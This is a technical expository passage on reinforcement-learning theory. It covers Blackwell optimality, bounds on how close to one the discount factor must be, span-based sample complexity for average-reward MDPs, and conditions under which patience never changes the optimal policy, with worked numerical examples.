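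*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* has a weaker target but covers a wider class of problems. Its third algorithm is designed to find a policy with nearly the best bias in any finite MDP, including those with irreversible choices. The agent needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The algorithm first estimates the optimal bias from discounted problems. This works because, by the Laurent expansion, subtracting g/(1−γ) from the discounted value leaves approximately h. The algorithm then uses the estimate to construct a new average-reward problem, which it solves with the paper's base algorithm. The estimates converge with probability 1, and the paper also gives a performance guarantee for the policies that the algorithm eventually produces.

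Near-ties are also a problem for a second algorithm in the same paper, which approximately solves the gain and relative-value equations and keeps a list of candidate actions whose estimated values are close to the best. With a single cutoff, an action whose true value lay exactly on the cutoff could enter and leave the list for ever as its estimate fluctuated. The algorithm therefore adds an action only if its estimate is within a small margin of the best, and removes it only if the estimate falls outside a larger margin. Because the estimates converge, no action can cross both margins infinitely often, so the list stops changing after a finite time.

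## Blackwell optimality and how close to one the discount factor must be

A policy that meets every criterion in Veinott's ladder is Blackwell-optimal, meaning that for some γ₀ below 1 it is discounted-optimal from every starting state at every discount factor between γ₀ and 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The theorem gives no method for finding γ₀, which depends on the MDP. In the Near and Far example, the Blackwell-optimal policy is Far for any finite wait, but γ₀ approaches 1 as the wait grows.

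### Why the best policy stops changing

Take a deterministic stationary policy with transition matrix P and reward vector r. Its vector of discounted values v satisfies v = r + γPv, or

> (I − γP) v = r

Cramer's rule solves this system by giving the value from state s as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is the determinant of I − γP, and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with r in place of column s. Both are polynomials in γ because a determinant is a sum of products of entries, and the denominator is never 0 for γ below 1. Each policy's value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, called a rational function. Near's value is 1/(1−γ) and Far's is 1.1γ^d/(1−γ).

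The difference between two policies' values from a given state is also a rational function of γ. Its numerator either is 0 everywhere or has finitely many roots, so the two values are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so there are finitely many such points in total. Let γ̄ be the largest one below 1.

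If a policy is optimal at some discount factor above γ̄, no other policy has a higher value there from any state. The difference between its value and another policy's cannot change sign between γ̄ and 1, because it would have to pass through 0 and create another meeting point. The policy therefore stays optimal as the discount factor rises toward 1, which proves the theorem. With infinitely many states or actions, the argument fails because the meeting points can accumulate at 1.

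*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same meeting points divide the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout.

### What a Blackwell-optimal agent does about delay

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is gain-optimal. When γ is close enough to 1, the gain term dominates the discounted value, so another policy with a higher gain from some state would also have a higher discounted value there. The original policy would then not be Blackwell-optimal.

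Unlike the gain, Blackwell optimality rules out needless delay. Like any discounting agent, a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the shorter of two unrewarded routes to the same stream of positive value. It will wait a million steps for Far only if no shorter route leads there.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that all Blackwell-optimal policies have the same discounted value at every γ, not only near 1, because two rational functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere. The discounted value is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, so these policies also have the same expected reward at every step, though some may be riskier than others.

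Gain-optimal policies can fail to be Blackwell-optimal even without an early phase that ends for good. Dewanto and Gallagher claim the opposite for recurrent MDPs, in which every policy keeps visiting every state. Their claim is correct if only one policy is gain-optimal, but a small example shows that it is wrong in general. At a work state, the agent can choose a hard shift, which pays 2 and always leads to a rest state, or a light shift, which pays 1.5 and leads to the rest state half the time and back to work otherwise. Resting pays 0 and leads back to work. Hard shifts earn 2 every 2 steps and light shifts earn 3 every 3 steps on average, so both have a gain of 1, and both keep visiting both states. From the work state their discounted values are

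> hard: 2/((1−γ)(1+γ))  light: 1.5/((1−γ)(1+γ/2))

The hard shift has the higher value at every γ below 1, so only the hard shift is Blackwell-optimal. At γ = 0.9, its value is 10.53, compared with 10.34 for the alternative.

### Switching back and forth

Far replaces Near once as γ rises, and Near never returns. In other MDPs the optimal policy can come back after losing its place. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the agent chooses once among three deterministic reward streams:

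| Action | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | 6 | −8 | 0 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| a₃ | 0 | 8/3 | −16/9 | 0 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The value of a₂ equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, is above 1 between those points, and is below 1 outside them. The value of a₃ equals 1 − (1 − 4γ/3)², so it is 1 at γ = 3/4 and lower everywhere else.

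| γ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Limit at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0.52 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 | 0 | −1.08 | −2 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

A very impatient agent chooses a₁ for its immediate reward of 1. A slightly more patient agent prefers the reward of 6 one step later, because the penalty of 8 that follows it is still heavily discounted. An even more patient agent returns to a₁, because the penalty now outweighs the reward. All three actions have a gain of 0, and the limits in the last column are their biases.

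Descartes' rule of signs limits how often the ranking of two reward streams can change as the discount factor varies. If we list the differences between their rewards step by step, the number of discount factors between 0 and 1 at which their values are equal cannot exceed the number of sign changes in the list. A point where the values touch without crossing counts twice. For a₂ against a₁, the list is −1, 6, −8, which changes sign twice, and the values are equal at two discount factors. For Far against Near, the list is a run of −1s followed by a run of 0.1s, so the values can be equal at most once. A plain choice between less now and more later therefore never switches back as the discount factor rises. Switching back requires something like a reward followed by a cost.

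Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that however the interval (0, 1) of discount factors is divided into an odd number N of segments, some MDP with N + 1 states and two actions has two policies that alternate as the unique optimum from one segment to the next. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and then nothing, while the other gives r(0), r(1), …, r(N−1) on successive steps and then nothing. The second action's value is a polynomial of degree N − 1 in γ, and the rewards can be chosen by interpolation so that it equals 1 exactly at the boundaries.

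If the longer stream pays rewards of about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60, the optimal choice switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The single payment is optimal below 0.2, the longer stream between 0.2 and 0.4, the single payment between 0.4 and 0.6, the longer stream between 0.6 and 0.8, and the single payment above 0.8. An experimenter who tested only 0.3 and 0.7 would find the longer stream optimal both times, but would be wrong to conclude that the optimal choice stays the same as the discount factor rises further.

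### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

In the three-action example, a₁ is the only Blackwell-optimal action, and it stays optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. At γ = 3/4, however, a₃ is also optimal, so an algorithm that finds one optimal policy may return a₃ instead. The Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, is 3/4 rather than 1/2.

Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier papers overlooked this difference, and they name Dewanto and Gallagher among those who treated the lower threshold as sufficient. They are right, but the correction affects only a small set of discount factors. Above the lower threshold the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal, so any other optimal policy must have the same value. Policy values are rational functions of the discount factor, and two different rational functions are equal at only finitely many points.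 Between 1/2 and 3/4, an exact solver can return a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal only at 3/4.

An approximate solver could return a₃ over a wider range of discount factors. The value of a₃ is within 0.001 of the optimum for every γ from about 0.726 to 0.774, so a solver with that tolerance could return a₃ anywhere in this range, although the total reward of a₃ is only 8/9 that of a₁.

### A bound from the spacing of polynomial roots

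To find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one discounted problem, we need an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor that we can calculate beforehand. This bound cannot depend on the number of states alone. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 per step, or take a reward of −1 once and move to a state that gives a reward of ε > 0 per step forever. Moving is better when γ is above 1/(1+ε). This threshold approaches 1 as ε shrinks, even though the problem has only two states and no randomness.

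The limit must therefore depend on how finely the data can vary. Suppose the MDP has n states, and all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator m, where no reward's numerator is larger than W in size. The first version of Grand-Clément and Petrik's paper shows that the Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

> η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n × W × m^(2n) × 4^n

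The proof uses the discount factors at which two policies have equal values. Each is a root of the numerator of the difference between those values. This numerator is a polynomial in γ of degree at most 2n − 1, and multiplying it by a power of m makes its coefficients integers. It also has a root at γ = 1, because the determinant of I − γP is 0 there for every policy. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance between any two distinct roots of such a polynomial, which depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. Any discount factor below 1 at which the two values are equal must therefore be at least that far from 1.

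For three states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, we have n = 3 and m = W = 1. Then N = 5, L = 384 and

> η = 1 / (2 × 5^4.5 × 385^5) ≈ 4 × 10^−17

Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10^−16 apart, so 1 − η rounds to 1 in this format.

(The version in the conference proceedings prints the same formula but defines m as the largest number of bits in any entry. That cannot be right. With ε = 2^−200 in the two-state example, the formula would promise a gap of about 10^−35, while the true gap is about 6 × 10^−61.)

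### How much smaller the gap can be made

The bound is loose by many orders of magnitude. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, attribute part of this looseness to Rump's theorem, which bounds the distance between every pair of roots, although only the distance to 1 matters. They study two-player games in which each state belongs to one player, with MDPs as the single-player case. For deterministic moves and whole-number rewards up to W, their gap is 1/(24W) divided by the number of ways to choose n items from 2n.

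*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest general bound so far. It compares only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because, at the Blackwell discount factor, a Blackwell-optimal policy ties with one that isn't. If we change the first policy into the second one state at a time, at least one change must turn a Blackwell-optimal policy into one that isn't. Every policy along the way is optimal at that discount factor, so the policies before and after this change tie there. Comparing them requires only one policy's value function and the effect of one different action, which lowers the degree of the polynomial from 2n − 1 to n − 1.

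They also write the polynomial in the interest rate i = (1−γ)/γ, so that the roots have to stay away from 0 instead of 1. A bound of Cauchy's then does the rest, and its proof takes a few lines. After dividing out any factor of i, let the polynomial be

> b₀ + b₁i + b₂i² + …

with whole-number coefficients no larger than H in size and b₀ not 0. Then b₀ is at least 1 in size. If i is below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in size, so they cannot cancel b₀, and the polynomial has no root there.

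With whole-number rewards up to W in size and transition probabilities with the common denominator M, this argument shows that the interest rate at the threshold is at least

> 1 / (4 × W × M^(n−1) × B)

where B is the largest number in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. For the three-state case B is 6, so the interest rate is at least 1/24 and the Blackwell discount factor is at most 24/25 = 0.96. The table gives the gap below 1 that each bound guarantees for deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1:

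| States | Grand-Clément and Petrik | Gaubert and colleagues | Allamigeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 10^−17 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8 × 10^−155 | 2 × 10^−7 | 5 × 10^−4 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^−3282 | 4 × 10^−31 | 1 × 10^−15 |

For three states, the upper bound of 0.96 can't be improved much. Suppose the agent can stay in a two-step loop with rewards of 1 and then 0, or take a single reward of −1 to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving the loop is better only for γ above about 0.78, so the worst-case threshold for three states lies somewhere between 0.78 and 0.96.

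Allamigeon and colleagues also credit Andersson and Miltersen with a bound of this general kind for stochastic games in 2009, which casts doubt on Grand-Clément and Petrik's claim to the first reduction without structural assumptions. Allamigeon and colleagues repair a set of bounds in the 2025 paper that relied on a number-theoretic theorem published without one of its conditions. The 2025 figures in the table do not depend on that theorem.

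### MDPs that need extreme patience

With random transitions, any bound must grow exponentially with the number of states. The proof in Allamigeon and colleagues' paper amounts to a coin game. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0 per step, or toss a coin for a reward of −1. Tails sends it home, while 49 heads in a row take it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The intermediate states give a reward of 0, and the whole game has 50 states.

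Playing has a gain of 1 and staying at home has a gain of 0, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is to play. But a run of 49 heads has a probability of 1 in 2^49, so a discounting agent should play only if 1−γ is below about 1.8 × 10^−15, which means an effective horizon of more than 560 trillion steps. The delay is finite on average and happens only once, but each extra state roughly doubles the effective horizon required.

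For these numbers, the upper bound allows horizons of up to about 5.6 × 10^29 steps. The dependence on M is exact, and the discrepancy comes almost entirely from the factor B. Whether any MDP needs that factor is an open problem.

The range is narrower for deterministic MDPs, where long waits cannot arise from improbable runs of luck. With rewards of a fixed maximum size, the best known upper bound on the required horizon grows like exp(c√n log n), where c is a constant. Allamigeon and colleagues construct MDPs that need at least exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), with a different constant. In these MDPs the agent either stays put for zero reward or goes round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial with a root extremely close to 1. The positive and negative rewards along the loop nearly cancel, so the agent needs a discount factor very close to 1 to choose correctly.

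Blackwell optimality calls for a discount factor so close to one largely because it must break ties between policies with the same long-run average reward. For deterministic MDPs with 50 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bounds in the same paper guarantee a gain-optimal policy with an effective horizon of about 83,000 steps, a bias-optimal policy with about a million, and a Blackwell-optimal policy with about 10^15. A far lower discount factor is therefore enough when only the long-run average reward matters.

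*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a discount-factor threshold for gain optimality in general MDPs and proves it tight on an example. Allamigeon and colleagues point out that evaluating this threshold requires already knowing which policies are gain-optimal.

### Why a tiny gap can still be computationally cheap

For a three-state MDP with γ = 1 − 4 × 10^−17, value iteration would need up to 1.6 × 10^17 iterations to cut its error to a thousandth of its initial value, which is about five years at a billion iterations a second. Grand-Clément and Petrik's reduction still gives a polynomial-time method because they solve the discounted problem by linear programming instead.

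The linear program has one unknown v(s) for each state. It minimises the sum of the unknowns, subject to

> v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a

Interior-point methods solve such a program in time polynomial in the number of digits in its coefficients. Writing 1 − 4 × 10^−17 takes only about 55 binary digits. In general, the number of digits in η grows polynomially with the size of the MDP's description, even though 1/η can grow exponentially. The calculation has to carry all those digits, so double precision is not enough.

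Rounding limits how close γ can usefully be to 1, well before the format runs out of numbers below 1. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) warns that with finite precision, a discount factor too close to 1 makes policies with equal gains indistinguishable. In the short form of the expansion, if 1−γ is 10^−15 and the gain is 1, the gain term is 10^15. Double-precision numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so a difference of 0.05 in the bias can disappear. In the paper's two-state example, where every policy has a gain of −1, any discount factor above 10/11 is high enough in exact arithmetic, so the usable range is wide.

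Policy iteration is less dependable than linear programming here. The standard bound on its number of rounds grows with 1/(1−γ), and *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that Howard's version can take exponentially many rounds under both discounted and average rewards, even if all moves are deterministic and no state has more than two actions. The same paper notes that Post and Ye's method avoids this problem for deterministic MDPs. They proved in 2015 a bound that does not depend on the discount factor, so their method can run at a γ close enough to 1 to find a gain-optimal policy, in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions.

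### Algorithms that never choose a discount factor

Two older methods compute a Blackwell-optimal policy directly. Grand-Clément and Petrik trace one to Smallwood in 1966 and to Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg in 1985. This method solves a linear program like the one above, but with Laurent series in place of ordinary numbers. The series are compared lexicographically, as policies are on Veinott's ladder. The simplex method only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares, so it also works on series.

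The method can also divide the whole range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into intervals on which one policy stays optimal. In the three-action example, it would find the boundaries at 1/4 and 1/2. It always finishes, but nobody has shown that it does so in polynomial time.

The other method solves a nested sequence of optimality equations for successively higher levels of n-discount optimality. O'Sullivan and Veinott showed in 2017 how to do this with three linear programs at each level. There is one more level than there are states, so 50 states require 153 programs. This method already ran in polynomial time before the reduction to a discounted problem. The reduction is simpler because it replaces the whole sequence with one standard program. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either older method.

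Gaubert and colleagues note that a counterexample by Oliver Friedmann shows that the policy-iteration version of the nested method, like Howard's algorithm, can take exponential time on deterministic two-player games.

The reduction also works for some problems where the older methods do not. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and each policy is judged by its worst case. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that a Blackwell discount factor still exists if each state and action has its own set of possible probabilities and each set is a polyhedron. The worst case then occurs at one of finitely many corners, so there are still finitely many rational functions to compare. No linear program is known for robust MDPs, so neither the older methods nor the polynomial-time guarantee applies. Value iteration and policy iteration still work, but the discount factor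 may have to be extremely close to 1.

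## Conditions under which a finite delay stops changing the optimal choice

A strict difference in gain eventually outweighs any fixed finite delay as the discount factor rises towards 1. Take two stationary policies in a finite MDP, option 1 with gain g₁ and option 2 with a lower gain g₂, and make the agent wait d unrewarded steps before option 1 begins. Then

> for every finite d there is a threshold below 1 such that option 1 has the higher discounted value at every γ between the threshold and 1

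The proof uses normalised values, which are discounted values multiplied by 1−γ. As γ approaches 1, the normalised value of a stationary policy approaches its gain. Waiting d steps multiplies option 1's value by γ^d, which also approaches 1 because d is fixed. The normalised values of the two options therefore approach g₁ and g₂. Since g₁ > g₂, option 1 has the higher value once γ is close enough to 1.

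This covers one-off delays. A recurring delay changes the gain itself, so the agent has to include it in g₁ before making the comparison.

### The order of the quantifiers

No single threshold works for every d. For any fixed γ below 1, let V₁ and V₂ be the discounted values of the two options without the wait, with V₂ positive. With the wait, option 1 is worth γ^d × V₁, which approaches 0 as d grows, so a long enough delay makes option 2 better again. If each waiting step gives a reward of w, option 1's value approaches w/(1−γ) instead, and a long enough delay still makes option 2 better if V₂ is above that limit.

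Each delay d has a discount factor large enough to stop it from changing the optimal choice, but no single discount factor works for all delays, only because d has no upper limit. If no delay can exceed 10,000 steps, the threshold for 10,000 steps also works for all shorter delays, and in the Near and Far example γ = 0.999991 is enough.

The delay may also be random, as long as it is finite with probability 1. Its discount factor E[γ^D] still approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, even if the mean wait is infinite. For example, Far is already the better choice at γ = 0.999 with the earlier wait of doubling lengths.

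### When the gains tie

Without a difference in gain, the threshold may not exist. Suppose an early option pays 1 at every step. A late option pays nothing for d steps, then 21 once, then 1 at every step for ever. Both have a gain of 1, and the late option offers a one-off bonus of 20 in return for the wait. It is better exactly when

> 20 > 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^d

Every term on the right is above 1, so a wait of 20 steps or more is not worthwhile at any γ below 1. The table compares this bonus with Far's permanent advantage of 0.1 per step.

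| Discount factor γ | Longest wait worth accepting for a bonus of 20 | Longest wait worth accepting for 0.1 more per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 18 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.999 | 19 steps | 95 steps |
| 0.999999 | 19 steps | 95,310 steps |

An impatient agent will wait longer for the bonus than for the permanent advantage. As the agent becomes more patient, the acceptable wait for the permanent advantage grows without limit, while the acceptable wait for the bonus levels off at 19 steps. If there is no bonus, the late option is worse at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, as when two unrewarded routes of different lengths lead to the same stream of rewards.

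### A bound that holds at every discount factor

The Laurent expansion describes the limit as γ approaches 1. Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, object that it is reliable only for γ sufficiently near 1, so it is poorly suited to choosing a particular discount factor. A short calculation gives a bound without this weakness.

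Under a stationary policy, the expected reward in a state equals the gain, plus the bias of that state, minus the expected bias of the next state. Add up these equations along a run, multiplying the one for step t by γ^t. Most of the bias terms nearly cancel, which leaves

> discounted value from s = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) − m

Here m is an average of the bias over the states the process visits later, with weight 1−γ on step 1, (1−γ)γ on step 2, and so on. Both h(s) and m lie between the policy's smallest and largest bias, so they differ by at most the span of the bias. The normalised value therefore differs from the gain by at most (1−γ) times this span.

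The threshold proposition then has an explicit form. Let H₁ and H₂ be the spans of the two options' biases over the states they visit, and let g₁ be positive. Option 1 is better despite the wait if

> 1−γ < (g₁ − g₂) / (d × g₁ + H₁ + H₂)

The final states of Near and Far have no variation in bias, so the condition becomes 1−γ < 1/(11d). This matches the estimate from the expansion, so that estimate is always safe to use. For loops A and B, with gains of 1 and 12/13 and a single wait of a million steps before A, the condition requires an effective horizon of about 13 million steps. The spans add only a few hundred steps.

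In a weakly communicating MDP, a similar bound holds for the best achievable values. Write g for the optimal gain and H for the span of the optimal bias. Then from every state and at every γ,

> the optimal normalised value is within (1−γ) × H of g

The lower half follows from applying the calculation to a gain-optimal policy. For the upper half, the relative-value equation takes a maximum over all actions when the optimal gain is constant, so no action's reward can exceed g plus the bias of the current state minus the expected bias of the next state. Summing these inequalities along a run bounds the discounted value of every policy from above, including policies that are good only in the short term. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, take this bound from a 2020 paper by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues.

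The span H is the reward that an agent following the optimal policy loses in the long run by starting in the worst state instead of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is at most the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time from one state to another when the agent uses the fastest policy for each trip. This is because an agent in a bad state can always travel to a good one, losing at most 1 per step. The span can be much smaller than the diameter, since many remote states are not worth visiting.

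### How patient an agent must be to get nearly the best gain

A good discounted value does not obviously imply a good gain, because an agent might have collected its reward early and then settled somewhere poor. Wang and colleagues rule this out with a fact about averages. In each state, a policy's discounted value is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run, "the value now" and "the value next" are equal, so

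> gain = (1−γ) × long-run average of the discounted value

A discounted-optimal policy has a normalised value of at least g − (1−γ)H in every state. An average of such numbers cannot be lower, so the policy's gain is also at least g − (1−γ)H. To keep the loss of gain within ε, it is enough to choose

> 1−γ = ε/H

which means an effective horizon of H/ε steps. Wang and colleagues state the result for this choice of γ with a loss of at most 8ε, because they bound the discounted values in a looser way. The agent need not solve the discounted problem exactly. If its policy falls short of the optimal discounted value by up to e, the guaranteed loss grows by (1−γ)e.

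An example with a slow exit to a better loop shows how close the rule comes to what an agent needs. At home, the agent can either stay and receive a reward of 0.5 per step or search and receive 0. Each step of searching has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can return home from the loop at any time. The MDP is communicating, the optimal gain is 1, and the span is 1,000, because a search takes 1,000 steps on average and the reward at each step is 1 below the gain.

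The normalised value of searching is γ/(γ + 1,000(1−γ)), compared with 0.5 for staying. Searching is better when the effective horizon is above 1,001 steps. The gain from staying is 0.5 lower than the gain from searching, so the rule guarantees the right choice for horizons above 2,000 steps, about twice the horizon needed.

The rule becomes more accurate as the gain from searching shrinks. If staying gives a reward of 0.99, searching is better for horizons above about 99,000 steps, and the rule gives 100,000. No general rule of this form could require a noticeably shorter horizon.

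The same argument can guarantee the best gain exactly. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest positive loss Δ across all of these policies and starting states. If (1−γ)H is below Δ, a deterministic discounted-optimal policy has a loss of 0. An agent rarely knows Δ in advance, which is one reason to settle for a gain within ε.

### Why irreversible choices need another condition

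If the optimal gain depends on the state, H may not help in choosing the discount factor. Zurek and Chen give an example with three states. In state 1, a safe action moves the agent to state 2, where it receives 0.5 per step forever, starting at once. A risky action pays 1 and usually leaves the agent in state 1, but with probability 1/T it leads to state 3, where every reward is 0. An agent that always takes the risky action reaches state 3 after T steps on average and earns nothing from then on. The optimal gains from the three states are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under the optimal policy, the reward equals the gain at every step, so H is 0.

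The rule 1−γ = ε/H would then allow any discount factor. But the risky action's discounted value is 1/(1−γ+γ/T), and the safe action is better only when the effective horizon is above T + 1 steps. With T = 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.999 takes the risky action and loses all of the gain.

The earlier proof fails here because the risky action does not satisfy the inequality behind the upper bound. Its reward per step is 0.5 above the optimal gain, and the relative-value equation for general MDPs excludes the action instead of limiting its reward. The action's downside appears only in the gain equation, as a 1/T chance per step of losing 0.5 per step forever. The delay that matters in this example is the wait before that loss begins. For a discounting agent, the expected loss has a discounted value of 0.5γ/(T(1−γ)), which exceeds the extra 0.5 only when γ/(1−γ) is above T.

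Zurek and Chen therefore add a bound B on the transient time of every deterministic stationary policy, which is the mean wait before the process enters a recurrent class. In the example, B is T. Every finite MDP has some finite B, so the result still covers all finite MDPs.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the time before the process settles can add at most B to a policy's discounted value. Once the process is inside a recurrent class, it can get from any state to any other, so the optimal gain is the same throughout the class and the argument based on H applies again. Adding up the possible errors gives a loss of gain of at most (1−γ)(B + 3H). The choice

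> 1−γ = ε/(B + H)

therefore limits the loss to 3ε, which is also the constant in Zurek and Chen's theorem for an exact discounted optimum. This can demand more patience than the problem needs, since B covers all policies, including ones that dawdle for no reason in a state that has nothing to do with the important choice.

### What a long horizon costs a learner

The reduction to a discounted problem was developed mainly for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. In the standard setting, the agent has a simulator, or generative model, that draws a random next state for any state and action. The agent's sample complexity is the number of draws it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose gain is within ε of the best. The figures below are per state-action pair, assume rewards between 0 and 1, and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

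Yujia Jin and Aaron Sidford used the reduction in 2021 with a discount factor based on the worst mixing time of any policy, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the current one. Wang and colleagues asked why the worst policy should affect the difficulty of finding the best one. If even one policy is periodic, moving through the same loop of states forever, its starting state always affects its current one and the worst mixing time is infinite. The span is still finite in that case, and it is never more than eight times the worst mixing time.

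A general-purpose method for discounted problems needs about 1/((1−γ)³e²) draws to get within e of the optimal discounted value. If 1−γ is of order ε/H, then e can be of order H, because e multiplied by 1−γ is then of order ε. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that about H/ε³ draws are enough, and proved that every method needs at least about H/ε² in the worst case.

Zurek and Chen closed the gap by showing that the discounted problem is easier than its general worst case. In a weakly communicating MDP, the large term g/(1−γ) is the same from every state, so the next few steps can change the agent's expected discounted reward by only about H. The variance of the total discounted reward under the optimal policy is therefore at most of order H/(1−γ), compared with 1/(1−γ)² in the general worst case. This reduces the number of draws to H/ε². For general MDPs, they proved upper and lower bounds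 of (B + H)/ε², which agree up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on B is unavoidable because an agent in their three-state example needs about T draws to see the risky action fail once.

All of these methods required the value of H, or B + H, to choose γ. Zurek and Chen also proved that an agent cannot in general find a useful upper bound on H from a number of samples that depends only on H. For any number of samples, there are two four-state MDPs, one with a span of 1 and the other with an arbitrarily large span, that an agent cannot reliably distinguish using that many samples.

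An agent can avoid this problem without estimating H if it finds a discount factor that works. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) achieves the H/ε² rate this way. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) describes the technique as a statistical test that selects one of a modest number of candidate discount factors. It also removes the remaining logarithmic factors in the dependence on H and ε, though its best result again requires knowing the span in advance. The same paper analyses a method without discounting, which estimates the transition probabilities and computes a bias-optimal policy for the estimated MDP. That method needs no prior knowledge, but its guarantee depends on the diameter instead of the span and is generally weaker, so discounting can be useful even to an agent that cares only about average reward.

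Other methods do not build a model of the transitions. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* does not need H as an input. It uses H²/ε² draws, and its stopping rule ends the search in finite time with probability 1. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor that rises during training. In one schedule, γ is k/(k+1) in the k-th round, so the effective horizon grows by one step per round, and the round uses roughly k² draws. After K rounds the agent has used about K³ draws and its estimate of the optimal gain is off by about H/K, so reaching error ε takes H³/ε³ draws. Finding a good policy takes a different schedule and H⁵/ε⁵ draws, although several agents can share the work.

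| Method | Draws per state-action pair | With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 | Needs H in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H/ε³ | 10^9 | Yes |
| Zurek and Chen | H/ε² | 10^7 | Yes |
| *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity* | H/ε² | 10^7 | No |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* | H²/ε² | 10^10 | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | H⁵/ε⁵ | 10^25 | No |

Without a simulator, not knowing the span can add a lot of regret. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) compares two MDPs in which the agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1/2 or move slowly to another state. In the first MDP, the distant state gives a reward of 1 forever and the span is large. In the second, moving there has no lasting benefit and the span is 1/2. An agent that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the first MDP without making the move, but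 an agent that doesn't know this has to make the move to find out. The paper proves that the regret from this early exploration grows with the square of the span, multiplied by the numbers of states and actions.

### Environments where patience never matters

In some environments, no reward function makes the optimal choice depend on γ. Theorem 5.3 in the December 2020 version of the preprint *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact test for this in deterministic MDPs. The possible moves are fixed, while the rewards, which depend only on the state, can vary. A policy shift occurs if the set of optimal policies changes as γ varies between 0 and 1.

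Some reward function causes a shift in the agent's choice at a starting state exactly when the agent can move from there to two states X and Y, some state Z can follow Y but not X, and at least one of these holds:

> the agent cannot move from the start to Z in one step
>
> the agent can move from X neither back to X nor to Y

Suppose the agent chooses between two final states and can enter either at once. The test finds no possible shift, and the agent picks the final state with the higher reward at every γ. Now suppose the agent must pass through one waiting state to reach the second final state. Let X be the first final state, Y the waiting state and Z the second final state. The first condition then holds because the agent can no longer reach Z in one step. With rewards of 1 in X, 0 in Y and 1.1 in Z, the choice changes at γ = 1/1.1.

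The second condition covers choices that remove the agent's access to something it could have had immediately. Suppose X gives a reward of 1 and leads only to a worthless final state, while Y is a final state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step. The agent can also go straight to the worthless state. Here Z is Y. The agent prefers X when γ is below 0.1 and Y when γ is above 0.1, because choosing X means giving up all the later rewards in Y.

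If neither condition can be met, the agent should always move to the next state with the highest reward. Let X be that state, and consider any path that begins at a different state. If the path's second state can also follow X, the agent can visit X first and then join the path without losing time. Otherwise, that second state must be one the agent could have entered at the start, so its reward is no higher than X's. The agent can then either stay in X or follow the path one step behind, until it finds a move that lets it catch up. No state on the path before that point has a higher reward than X, so starting at X is never worse, whatever γ is.

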